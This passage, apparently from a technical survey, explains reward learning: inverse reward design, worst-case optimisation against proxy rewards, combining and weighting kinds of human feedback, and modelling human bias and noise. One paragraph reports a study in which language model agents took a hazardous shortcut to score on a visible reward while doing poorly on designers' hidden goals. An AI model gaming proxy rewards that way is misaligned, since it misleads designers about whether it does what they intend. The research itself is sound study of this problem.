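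They then asked 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, to design rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward to measure regret against, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding, not leaving the road and not stopping. Violations were fewest when the robot chose the environments. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules but, for instance, narrowly missed another vehicle, so a search for rule violations alone would have overlooked these failures.

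The method takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan under every sampled reward in every candidate environment. It also needs a source of environments that includes the case the designer didn't foresee. He and Dragan note that if deployment differs drastically from the development environments, the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways. A designer who never thought of lava may not have built it into the simulator either. Questions can therefore settle doubts about terrain that the robot can show the designer, but the robot still needs worst-case planning for terrain that neither of them has seen.

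### Training against every plausible reward

Recent work applies the worst-case idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, where solving a planning problem for every candidate reward is infeasible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well under the worst reward in a set. The set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, measured over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits, equals a chosen number ρ.

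Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward on that scale, and let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the states and actions it visits differ from those of the reference policy. The worst true reward it could be getting on average is

ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − m²)

The first term rewards a high proxy score, and the second penalises going where the reference policy rarely goes. For a policy with m = 1 and D = 2, the worst case is 0.46 if ρ = 0.9 and −0.52 if ρ = 0.4. The reference policy scores 0, so the policy is guaranteed to improve on it in the first case but not in the second.

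The reference policy's visits play a similar role to the training environment in inverse reward design. Where the policy never goes, the proxy gives no information about the true reward, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Inverse reward design derives its set of plausible rewards from a model of how the designer chose the proxy, and weights those rewards by probability. Liu and colleagues need no model of the designer, but they have to choose ρ, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values in each task and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9.

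The five tasks included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management. The new method had better worst-case reward than ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Some advantage is to be expected here, since the new method optimises worst-case reward. On the true reward, it was only competitive.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many far-fetched rewards and shows which weights would hurt the policy most. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features that were missing in training, so the lava problem can also arise in the choice of features.

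One of the five tasks was training a language model. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The method had a better worst case than an ensemble, which combines several reward models. The experiment applies worst-case training to language models, but not inverse reward design, because it does not represent the situations that a designer had in mind. It also does not show how people would judge the results.

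Language models can fail in the way Lavaland was built to study. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on text versions of small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a world with a shortcut through a hazard, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap. Part of the problem was that the prompts left out the goal of each task. In a boat-racing world, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, though another model reached 48.4 without being told.

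In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to keep asking. They prove a lower bound on how much information a reward function must carry about the true reward for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as each particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable. It applies to any reward function fixed before the agent learns about its environment, however the designer produced it. The mean of a belief from inverse reward design is one such function, so the bound still applies if the designer only refines the proxy by inference.

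The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, or at best that outcomes fall into known groups whose members have equal rewards. A robot that judges terrain by its features relies on much richer regularities, such as grass being equally bad in every garden, so the bound may be far too pessimistic for it. Marklund and colleagues suggest several remedies, including an agent that keeps learning and asks its designer about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

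## Combining kinds of feedback and learning from which kind a person picks

The designer who writes a robot's proxy reward may later push its arm, choose between two of its plans or switch it off. Each of these signals has a probability under every candidate reward, so the robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues write the likelihood of n signals as

P(c_1, …, c_n | r) = Π_i [exp(beta_i · r(psi_i(c_i))) / Σ exp(beta_i · r(psi_i(c′)))]

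Each factor is the usual Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient.

In the garden example, the proxy "penalise grass" left the robot with a belief of 0.88 that grass is bad and 0.5 that lava is bad. Suppose the robot now shows the designer the two routes in the new garden, and she picks dirt over the lava shortcut. The probability of that choice is 0.73 if lava carries a penalty of 3 and 0.12 if it is harmless, so the robot's belief that lava is bad rises to 0.86. Its belief that both terrains are bad rose from 0.25 to 0.44 after the proxy, and now rises to 0.76.

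A signal counts for more when its probability differs more between the candidate rewards, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule for weighing a comparison against a proxy reward. Many other methods add up one training loss per kind of feedback, and somebody has to choose the weights. In the Boltzmann model, the betas set the weights, so a wrong beta gives a signal the wrong weight.

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent given the reward. This means that someone who already knew what the designer wanted could not predict her answer to the comparison any better by seeing her proxy. If she picks the dirt route only to be consistent with the proxy she wrote earlier, the assumption fails and the robot counts one judgement twice. Jeon and colleagues consider the assumption natural when the robot asks for one kind of feedback at a time.

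### Three signals for one robot arm

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot arm that must trade off efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. They represent the possible trade-offs with a grid of 1,371 weight vectors of equal length with no negative weights. For each vector, a motion planner supplies the best trajectory it can find.

The robot first receives a proxy reward with equal weights on the three features, which produces the right behaviour in two training environments. The robot keeps every candidate reward that would have produced the same behaviour. Many candidates remain, and in two test environments some of them lead to bad trajectories, such as passing too close to the person.

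Next, the robot shows a plan that gives up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, and the person supplies a more efficient version. This removes the candidates that rank the robot's plan above the improved one. Finally, the person compares two trajectories and picks the more efficient one. In all four environments, every candidate still on the grid now gives a trajectory with the same feature totals as the trajectory from the true reward. The robot has not identified the exact weights, but the remaining differences don't affect what it does in these environments.

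The robot in this case study uses the infinite-beta version of the formula, so it keeps only the candidates that satisfy every inequality. One mistaken answer would permanently remove the true reward, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood would only make it less probable. Jeon and colleagues chose the true weights and worked out the answers from them, so the case study illustrates how the signals fit together but does not test them with users.

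### Asking for the most informative kind

If the robot can choose what to ask for, it can pick the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the person's own noise. Active inverse reward design uses the same measure to pick sets of proxies, and Jeon and colleagues use it to choose between kinds of feedback.

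Take the earlier example with three trajectories, where a, b and c are worth 2, 1 and 0 under hypothesis 1, and 1, 2 and 0 under hypothesis 2. With even odds and beta = 1, the gains are:

| Request | Expected gain in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Compare a and b | 0.160 |
| Demonstrate the task | 0.146 |
| Compare a and c | 0.026 |

The demonstration does slightly worse than the best comparison because about 9% of the time the person will produce c, which gives no evidence either way. It does much better than comparing a randomly drawn pair, which has an average gain of 0.071.

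Demonstrations have a larger advantage at the start when there are more candidate rewards. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit. If eight rewards are equally likely and each has a different best trajectory, a perfect demonstration provides three bits. The advantage disappears once all the remaining candidates have the same best trajectory, because the robot can then predict a perfect demonstration and only comparisons can separate the candidates.

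Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. They used eight maps of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values. In each of 10 rounds, the algorithm chose a start, a goal and a request, and a simulated person answered without error. They measured regret on the test maps against the best trajectory under the true reward, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

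Demonstrations narrowed the set of candidates quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons narrowed it more slowly but eventually further. An algorithm that could request either kind ended with lower average and maximum regret than one using only demonstrations, and needed fewer rounds than one using only comparisons. It tended to request demonstrations first and comparisons later, an order that two earlier systems had fixed by hand.

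The algorithm in this experiment treated answers as hard constraints and chose the request that would leave the smallest set of candidates. Despite the experiment's purpose, it used neither the Boltzmann likelihood nor the information-gain formula. It scored a demonstration by the average size of the remaining set and a comparison by the larger of the two possible sizes. Since the worst case is never smaller than the average, this scoring favours demonstrations. But the runs with only one kind of feedback show the same pattern, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

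The information-gain formula also does not account for how long each request takes the person to answer. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot could include this time in its choice. A comparison would then often be the better request, even early on, if the person can answer several in the time one demonstration takes.

### The kind of feedback as evidence

When several kinds of feedback are available at once, the person also chooses between them. Someone who switches a robot off could perhaps have corrected it, and decided not to. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and treat it as a further reward-rational choice. The person first picks a type of feedback, with choice set C_i, and then a signal within it:

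P(C_i | r) = exp(beta_0 · E[r(ξ) | C_i]) / Σ exp(beta_0 · E[r(ξ) | C_j])

P(c | r) = P(C_i | r) · P(c | r, C_i)

The average E is over the trajectories that would result if the person used that type, including any mistakes they would make in using it. The coefficient beta_0 describes how well the person picks a type, separately from how well they carry it out. (If the same signal belongs to more than one type, the robot adds up the products.)

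Suppose a robot is heading for a goal through lava, and a person can either steer it onto a safe detour or switch it off. All the corrections end at the goal, so the robot can't learn from the correction alone how much the goal is worth. Suppose the detour reduces the reward by 1, the goal is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, and stopping is worth 0. For simplicity, there is only one possible correction, and choosing "off" always means pressing the switch.

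Correcting the robot is then worth 1 if the goal is valuable and −1 if it isn't. With beta_0 = 1, the person corrects with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. After a correction, the robot's belief that the goal is valuable rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the robot ignored the meta-choice, its belief would stay at 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with two layouts. In one, every correction would have taken the robot through lava, so the best response was to switch it off. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was best, and the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered because the person had not switched it off. This robot had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with beta_0. It had no advantage at beta_0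 = 0, where people pick a type of feedback at random.

The experiment used feedback generated from the same two-stage formula and gave the robot the correct beta_0. It therefore measures how much information the meta-choice would carry if people made it this way, but it can't establish that they do.

#### When people don't choose the type well

A further experiment varied the value of beta_0 that the robot assumed, from 0 to 10. When the robot assumed that people choose the type of feedback well but they chose at random, its beliefs were far from the correct ones and its regret was high. When the simulated people chose moderately well, with a true beta_0 of 2.5, 5 or 7.5, a wrong assumption changed the robot's beliefs very little.

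In the lava example, a robot that assumes beta_0 = 3 will give the goal a 0.95 probability of being valuable if the person makes a correction, and 0.05 if the person presses the switch. If the person picks between the two by habit, the right probability in both cases is 0.5, and the robot will be nearly certain of something false half the time. If instead the person's beta_0 is 3 and the robot assumes 1, its probability after a correction moves in the right direction, but only to 0.73 when it should reach 0.95.

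The assumed value of beta_0 that gave the lowest regret was not always the true one. This can happen because Jeon and colleagues measure regret as if the robot drew one reward at random from its belief and planned for that reward, and such a robot can gain from overconfidence. In the example with a true beta_0 of 1, it would draw the right reward 61% of the time if it assumed beta_0 = 1, and 71% of the time if it assumed beta_0 = 3. The result doesn't justify exaggerating beta_0 in a robot that plans with its whole belief.

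Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the meta-choice if a person is poor at picking feedback types. They also mention effort, which their model leaves out. Moving a heavy robot arm can take much more effort than pressing a switch. In the example, a press lowers the belief that the goal is valuable to 0.27. If correcting the robot takes effort worth 1, the belief should fall only to 0.36, because someone who values the goal might also press the switch to avoid that effort.

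### How recent systems combine feedback

Recent systems combine several kinds of feedback without modelling why the person chose each kind. They differ in how much of the Boltzmann likelihood they keep.

| Work | Kinds of feedback | Model of the person | Method of combining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metz and colleagues | Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, comparisons of descriptions | Boltzmann, except for ratings and descriptions, which use squared error | Average separate reward models |
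| Baur and colleagues | Comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, stops | Boltzmann for comparisons and demonstrations, other probability models for the rest | Multiply the likelihoods |
| Brown and colleagues | Comparisons, successful and failed demonstrations, rankings of demonstrations | Boltzmann, with smaller choice sets | Multiply the likelihoods |
| Larian and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, stops | Boltzmann in the limit of infinite beta | Keep the rewards that satisfy every inequality |

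In all four cases the feedback was simulated, so none of the results depends on how real people behave.

#### Averaging or multiplying

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of their six kinds of feedback, using 10,000 pieces of each kind per dataset. For demonstrations, they kept the Boltzmann form but reduced the choice set to the demonstration and a trajectory of random behaviour. They tested the models in ten environments, mostly simulated walking robots and driving tasks.

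Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best. A description here is a score for a group of similar states and actions, and the simulation set it to the group's average true reward. Few people could supply such a number, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

They then averaged the predictions of all six models. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't reliably fix this, possibly because the models' uncertainty estimates were poor.

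Averaging reward models is different from multiplying likelihoods. Suppose one model has learned that a rug is worth −2, while another was trained without feedback about rugs and predicts 0. The average is −1, as if the 0 were based on evidence that rugs are harmless. When the robot multiplies likelihoods, feedback unrelated to rugs has the same probability whatever a rug is worth, so it doesn't change the estimate. Separately trained models may also use different scales, since choices determine the reward only up to a constant and a scale.

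Baur and colleagues compared averaging separate reward models with MAVRL, their method of learning one reward from all the feedback. They scored policies so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. In a grid world with a cliff, averaging scored 54.9 and MAVRL scored 100. In a simulated moon landing, averaging scored 59.9 and MAVRL scored 93.5.

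#### Whether more kinds help

Baur and colleagues found that different kinds of feedback reveal different parts of the reward. In their grid worlds, demonstrations left little uncertainty along the demonstrated path but a lot elsewhere. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it. Comparisons gave information about a wider area, though they sometimes led the robot to overvalue places it often passed through.

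With a fixed amount of each kind of feedback, using all four kinds gave the best or nearly the best score in four of six environments. One exception was the moon landing, where demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four kinds scored 93.5. But using four kinds also gave the robot more feedback in total, so Baur and colleagues repeated the test with the same total number of samples for every combination.

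| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Moon landing | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

On an equal budget, a good pair could do far better than any single kind of feedback, but using all four was often worse than choosing well among them. An automatic search set the split between kinds in each environment and could have given nearly all the samples to the best pair, so part of the shortfall is presumably due to an imperfect search. The budget also counts a demonstration and a press of a stop button equally, although they would take very different amounts of a person's time.

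Brown and colleagues likewise found no mixture that was best in every task. They gave their method, LEOPARD, either one kind of feedback or proportionally smaller amounts of several, and ran each combination 16 times. Successful demonstrations alone worked best in the moon-landing and four-legged robot tasks. Comparisons plus successful demonstrations worked best in HalfCheetah, and a mixture of everything worked best in a small grid world with a cliff. They describe the results as mixed and noisy.

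Collecting several kinds of feedback can help when one kind is unreliable. Baur and colleagues made one kind at a time much noisier than the robot assumed. For example, they generated nearly random comparisons with beta = 0.01, while the robot assumed beta = 5. With all four kinds available, the robot kept at least 90% of its score in the grid worlds when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable.

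Bad demonstrations did much more damage, leaving the robot with 38%, 50% and 77% of its score in the three grid worlds. This is probably because every action in a demonstration contributes a factor to the likelihood. The robot assumed beta = 10 for demonstrations, so a single choice between two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.5 shifts the odds by up to a factor of about 148. The other feedback is then unlikely to outweigh even a few random actions.

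#### Rankings and failures

The general formula fits poorly when a person demonstrates what not to do, because they haven't chosen the best option from any set. Brown and colleagues instead turn feedback into partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others and may leave the rest unranked. They model each trajectory in an ordering as a Boltzmann choice from a set containing it and every trajectory ranked below it.

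Suppose a person supplies a success and a failure, and the robot's own behaviour falls in between. If their rewards are 2, 0 and 1, the probability of this ordering with beta = 1 is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) · e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 · 0.73 = 0.49

The first factor is the probability of choosing the success out of all three, and the second is the probability of choosing the robot's behaviour over the failure. If all three were worth the same, the product would be one in six. Rewards that rank the success highest and the failure lowest give a higher probability, so the robot shifts its belief towards them.

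This method assumes that the robot's behaviour is always better than the failures and worse than the successes. Brown and colleagues had to change the ordering in the cliff world because the robot's early attempts were often as bad as the failures. The ordering would also be wrong if the robot became better than the person, because it would still rank the person's demonstration above anything the robot did.

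#### A teacher who picks the environment too

Larian and colleagues study how a teacher should select feedback. Their simulated teacher knows the true reward and tries to convey it with little effort. The method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first selects environments one at a time, favoring those that add inequalities the others can't provide. Within those environments, it then selects feedback that takes little effort to give and covers as many of the inequalities as possible.

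Larian and colleagues measured how far demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops each narrow the possible rewards. With unlimited feedback, corrections narrowed them more than demonstrations did. Stops were the least informative, whether the teacher gave five pieces of feedback or an unlimited number, because each stop compares a single planned trajectory with halting partway along it.

The selected lessons led to much lower regret in new environments than spreading the same budget evenly. A robot asking its own questions couldn't copy the method exactly, because the teacher uses the true reward to choose the lessons. The learner is also simpler than in the other systems, because the inequalities don't allow for mistaken answers.

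## The rationality coefficient and errors that are not random

A robot that combines several kinds of feedback needs a rationality coefficient for each kind, and the right values can differ widely for the same person. Someone may be good at comparing two routes, which only requires looking at them, but bad at demonstrating one with a joystick, which requires planning the route, steering accurately and knowing how the robot responds.

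In the first garden, either the path is worth 1 and the lawn 0, or the reverse. Suppose a person who prefers the path demonstrates with beta = 0.5 and compares with beta = 3. They steer the robot across the lawn by mistake, then pick the path in a comparison. A robot that knows both coefficients lowers its belief that they prefer the path from 0.5 to 0.38 after the demonstration, then raises it to 0.92 after the comparison. If the robot uses the same beta for both signals, the signals cancel out and the belief ends at 0.5, whatever that beta is.

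### The cost of a beta that is too high

Suppose the person chooses with beta = 1, so they pick the better option 73% of the time, and the robot sees a single choice. The table shows the robot's belief for several assumed values of beta. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the robot assigns to the truth, so lower is better. A robot that observes no choices has a log loss of 1.

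| Assumed beta | Belief in the truth after a correct choice | Belief in the truth after a mistake | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.95 |

With the correct beta, one human mistake lowers the robot's belief in the true reward to 0.27. If the robot assumes beta = 5, the same mistake lowers it to 0.007. Overestimating beta by a factor of three makes the robot do worse on average than if it had learned nothing, while underestimating it by the same factor does little harm.

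### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate beta separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. (In their model of a stop, the person sees the planned trajectory and picks the step at which it should end.) They first tell the person which reward to pursue. They then collect feedback and pick the beta that makes it most probable:

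fitted beta = the value that maximises Σ log P(c | known reward, beta)

Because the reward is known, its scale is fixed too, which choices alone cannot achieve.

In the simulations, the robot moved over a 10-by-10 grid of coloured cells and considered 1,000 possible rewards for the four colours. The simulated person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, and then five more from which the robot inferred an unknown reward. The fitted betas were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where the best policy for the true reward scores 0 and a random policy scores 1.

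When people were much noisier than the default of beta = 1 implies, fitting beta led to significantly lower regret, about as low as knowing the true beta. When they were less noisy, using the default hardly raised regret. It made the inferred weights less accurate, but apparently in ways that seldom changed the best route.

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when beta is uncertain, and support this with three propositions. The first two are too strong. The third is sound as an upper bound: after a mistake that reduces the person's reward by g, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−beta · g).

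The first proposition, that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed beta if the person never errs, does not always hold, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. If the path is really worth 1 and the lawn 0.9, the probability of choosing the path at beta = 1 is 0.52. A wrong reward that values the lawn at 0 gives a probability of 0.73, so it fits the choice better. The second proposition, that the robot grows more confident as beta rises, does not always hold either. In the earlier example where the person picks a over c, the belief in hypothesis 1 rises from 0.50 at beta = 0 to 0.55 at beta = 1, but returns to 0.50 at infinite beta. The advice therefore rests mainly on the third proposition and the simulations.

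The researchers also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the interface at six steps per second and having the robot keep sliding in its last direction when it received no input. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. For each reward, the researchers fitted beta to the feedback on the other four.

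Fitting the rationality coefficient improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These results come from 35 trials. Trials by the same person are related, so the p-values may overstate the evidence if the test treated all trials as independent. The study also tested a case in which the researchers had made the two kinds of feedback differ in difficulty.

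### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on beta, even when a person is equally rational in giving each kind. Demonstrations were the most informative at high beta, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low beta.

Suppose there are sixteen routes. The person's favourite is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The robot knows that the favourite is one of four routes, each equally likely. It can ask the person for a demonstration or for a comparison of two of the four.

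| Beta | Expected gain from a demonstration, in bits | Expected gain from a comparison, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.47 |

At beta = 1, the person demonstrates one of the twelve irrelevant routes 68% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from those demonstrations. A comparison removes those routes from the choice set. At beta = 5, the person usually demonstrates the favourite route, but a comparison leaves that route out half the time. A fixed schedule of demonstrations first and comparisons later would therefore waste the early requests when beta is low.

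A wrong beta can affect both which feedback the robot asks for and how it interprets that feedback. To separate these effects, Ghosal and colleagues gave the robot the correct betas for one step, for both or for neither. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. Correct values mattered most for choosing what to ask for, because the robot otherwise failed to ask for comparisons. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and the default was 10. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations with either set of values, so correct values mattered most for interpreting the demonstrations.

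### Errors that do not average out

In the Boltzmann model, errors are random, so enough observations will correct for them. People also make systematic errors, which recur in the same direction. For example, a myopic person might halve the value of a reward for each step of delay. If they can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 four steps later, they see the later reward as worth 3 · 0.5⁴, or 0.19, and with beta = 1 they take the immediate reward about 69% of the time.

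A robot starts with even odds on whether the later reward is worth 3 or 0. It then sees ten choices, seven of them for the immediate reward.

| Robot's model of the person | Belief that the later reward is worth 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, beta = 1, no myopia | 0.0001 |
| Boltzmann, beta = 0.1, no myopia | 0.35 |
| Boltzmann, beta = 1, correct myopia | 0.51 |

With the correct model, the robot infers almost nothing from these choices. If the model instead lowers beta but leaves out myopia, the robot is less sure of the wrong answer, but its belief still moves in the wrong direction, and more observations will move it further.

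Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases to see how far fitting beta can compensate for the biases. Myopic people discounted the future too much, people with extremal bias attended to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimists overestimated the probability of good outcomes. All of them also made random errors, with beta = 1 under their biased values. With demonstrations as the data, fitting beta reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. For a person with both myopia and extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the fitted beta and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

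For optimists, the best-fitting beta varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted to the calibration rewards transferred poorly. With extreme optimism, no Boltzmann policy came close to the behaviour under any reward. With extreme myopia, Boltzmann policies matched the behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the robot could not tell which reward was true.

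### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how well a robot could learn from biased people if it modelled them correctly. They started from the Bellman update, a rule planners use to compute the value of a state from the action with the highest expected reward, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. They then changed one part of the rule at a time. For example, replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, and lowering the discount factor gives myopia.

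They simulated these planners in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and calculated the robot's exact belief after trajectories of up to 30 steps. For every kind of bias except prospect bias, at least one setting let the robot learn more than it could from a perfectly rational person. In prospect bias, people perceive gains and losses on a compressed scale and may weigh losses more heavily. Optimism was the most informative bias, followed by a setting of "illusion of control" in which people underestimated their control over events.

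A rational person can behave the same way under many rewards. In one driving task, a simulated driver wanted to merge into another lane, and the robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight, so the robot gained almost no information (0.004 out of a possible 1.39, in natural-log units). A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and the robot gained 0.70.

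Boltzmann noise can be informative for a similar reason. If one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0, a rational person always picks the first. A noisy person with beta = 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the robot can infer the action's value from how often the person picks it. Chan and colleagues prove that noise can reveal everything about the reward in situations where perfect choice reveals nothing. The proof assumes the robot knows beta and the person's exact choice probabilities. With finite data, large values would be hard to tell apart, because a person would pick the first action 99.988% of the time if it were worth 9 and 99.995% if it were worth 10.

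Without a suitable model, the same biases make the robot's inferences much less accurate. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with beta = 10, its belief was sometimes worse than the one it started with. The high beta may be partly responsible, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting beta recovers much of the loss for some biases.

In many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a robot that confused two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one that ignored myopia. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people because researchers have no independent access to a real person's true reward. The study therefore measures how much a known bias can reveal about the reward, but does not address how a robot would find out which biases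 a person has.

### How wrong the model can be

Some errors in the model are harmless given enough data. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the reward has no fixed scale, assuming too high a beta only rescales the reward inferred from unlimited choices of one kind. The best behaviour stays the same. A wrong discount factor can be worse because it can reverse the order of the options, as in the myopia example.

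We cannot infer both a person's reward and their bias from any amount of behaviour without further assumptions, because someone with reward r and coefficient beta has the same choice probabilities as someone with reward −r and coefficient −beta.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

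Their first result is negative and applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. Each demonstrated action is also that person's most likely action.

The construction adds a tall, narrow spike of probability around each demonstrated action. The spikes contain little total probability, which keeps the divergence small but also means that a person who chose this way would rarely produce those demonstrations. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows that a small divergence is not enough for a guarantee, but it relies on a case that is unlikely in practice.

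Their second result is a guarantee under stronger conditions:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The divergence here is averaged over the states the person visits. The true reward must be the only one that best explains the data under the correct model. The log probability of each action must also be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that its downward curvature is at least c everywhere.

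With unlimited data, the inferred reward fits the data at least as well as the true reward under the robot's model. Because of the curvature, its advantage in fit is at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. That advantage cannot exceed the divergence between the person and the model at the true reward, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times that divergence.

Concavity rules out cases where raising a reward makes an action less likely and raising it further makes the action more likely again. Such cases can arise in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is optimal when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

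They also bound the divergence itself for two biases, myopia and false beliefs about how the world works. These bounds can be too loose to help. Their grid worlds have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's discount factor were 0.97, the myopia bound would allow a divergence of up to 500, although the squared reward error in these grid worlds cannot exceed 9.

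The simulations are more reassuring, because small divergences went with small reward errors in three grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft. This was true of myopic people in the grid worlds, people with false beliefs in both settings, and players who had not finished learning the landing game.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce better and worse models of human play. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate as the share of the human policy increased. The models improved because they included more of a policy trained on these same players, so a researcher who adds the wrong bias to a model cannot count on a similar improvement.

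These findings agree with those of Chan and colleagues. A Boltzmann model of a strongly biased person has a large error, so the guarantee allows a large error in the reward.

### Changing beta from one comparison to the next

Horter and colleagues replace the single beta usual in language-model training with one that falls when the annotator's choice looks biased. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and set

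beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply beta falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The reward model therefore learns little from the second.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke biases, such as the Linda problem. People read a description of a politically active woman, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. The simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed beta reduced this to under 2%, while training with the variable beta raised it to 67.6%.

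Several fixed values of beta, from 0.1 to 1, did about equally badly, as expected if changing a shared beta mostly rescales the learned reward.

On the smaller dataset, the variable beta also did much better than fixed values, but its gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant, as there were only 21 test questions. Results also depended heavily on the language model used to judge bias. On the larger dataset, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over fixed-beta training for each of the 21 kinds of bias that this model detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds it detected less than 55% of the time.

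The variable beta is better understood as a weight on each training example than as a model of the annotator. Because beta depends on which response the annotator picked, the probabilities of the two possible choices no longer add up to 1. If the correct response scores one point higher, and beta is 0.95 when the annotator picks it and 0.05 otherwise, the probabilities are 0.72 for the correct response and 0.49 for the other. A low beta also treats a biased choice as nearly random, when in these data it is predictably wrong. Discounting such choices still helps if the judge can recognise them. But a judge that can reliably pick out the biased response in these questions has nearly solved them already, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle preferences without a known right answer.

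### A person who is still learning

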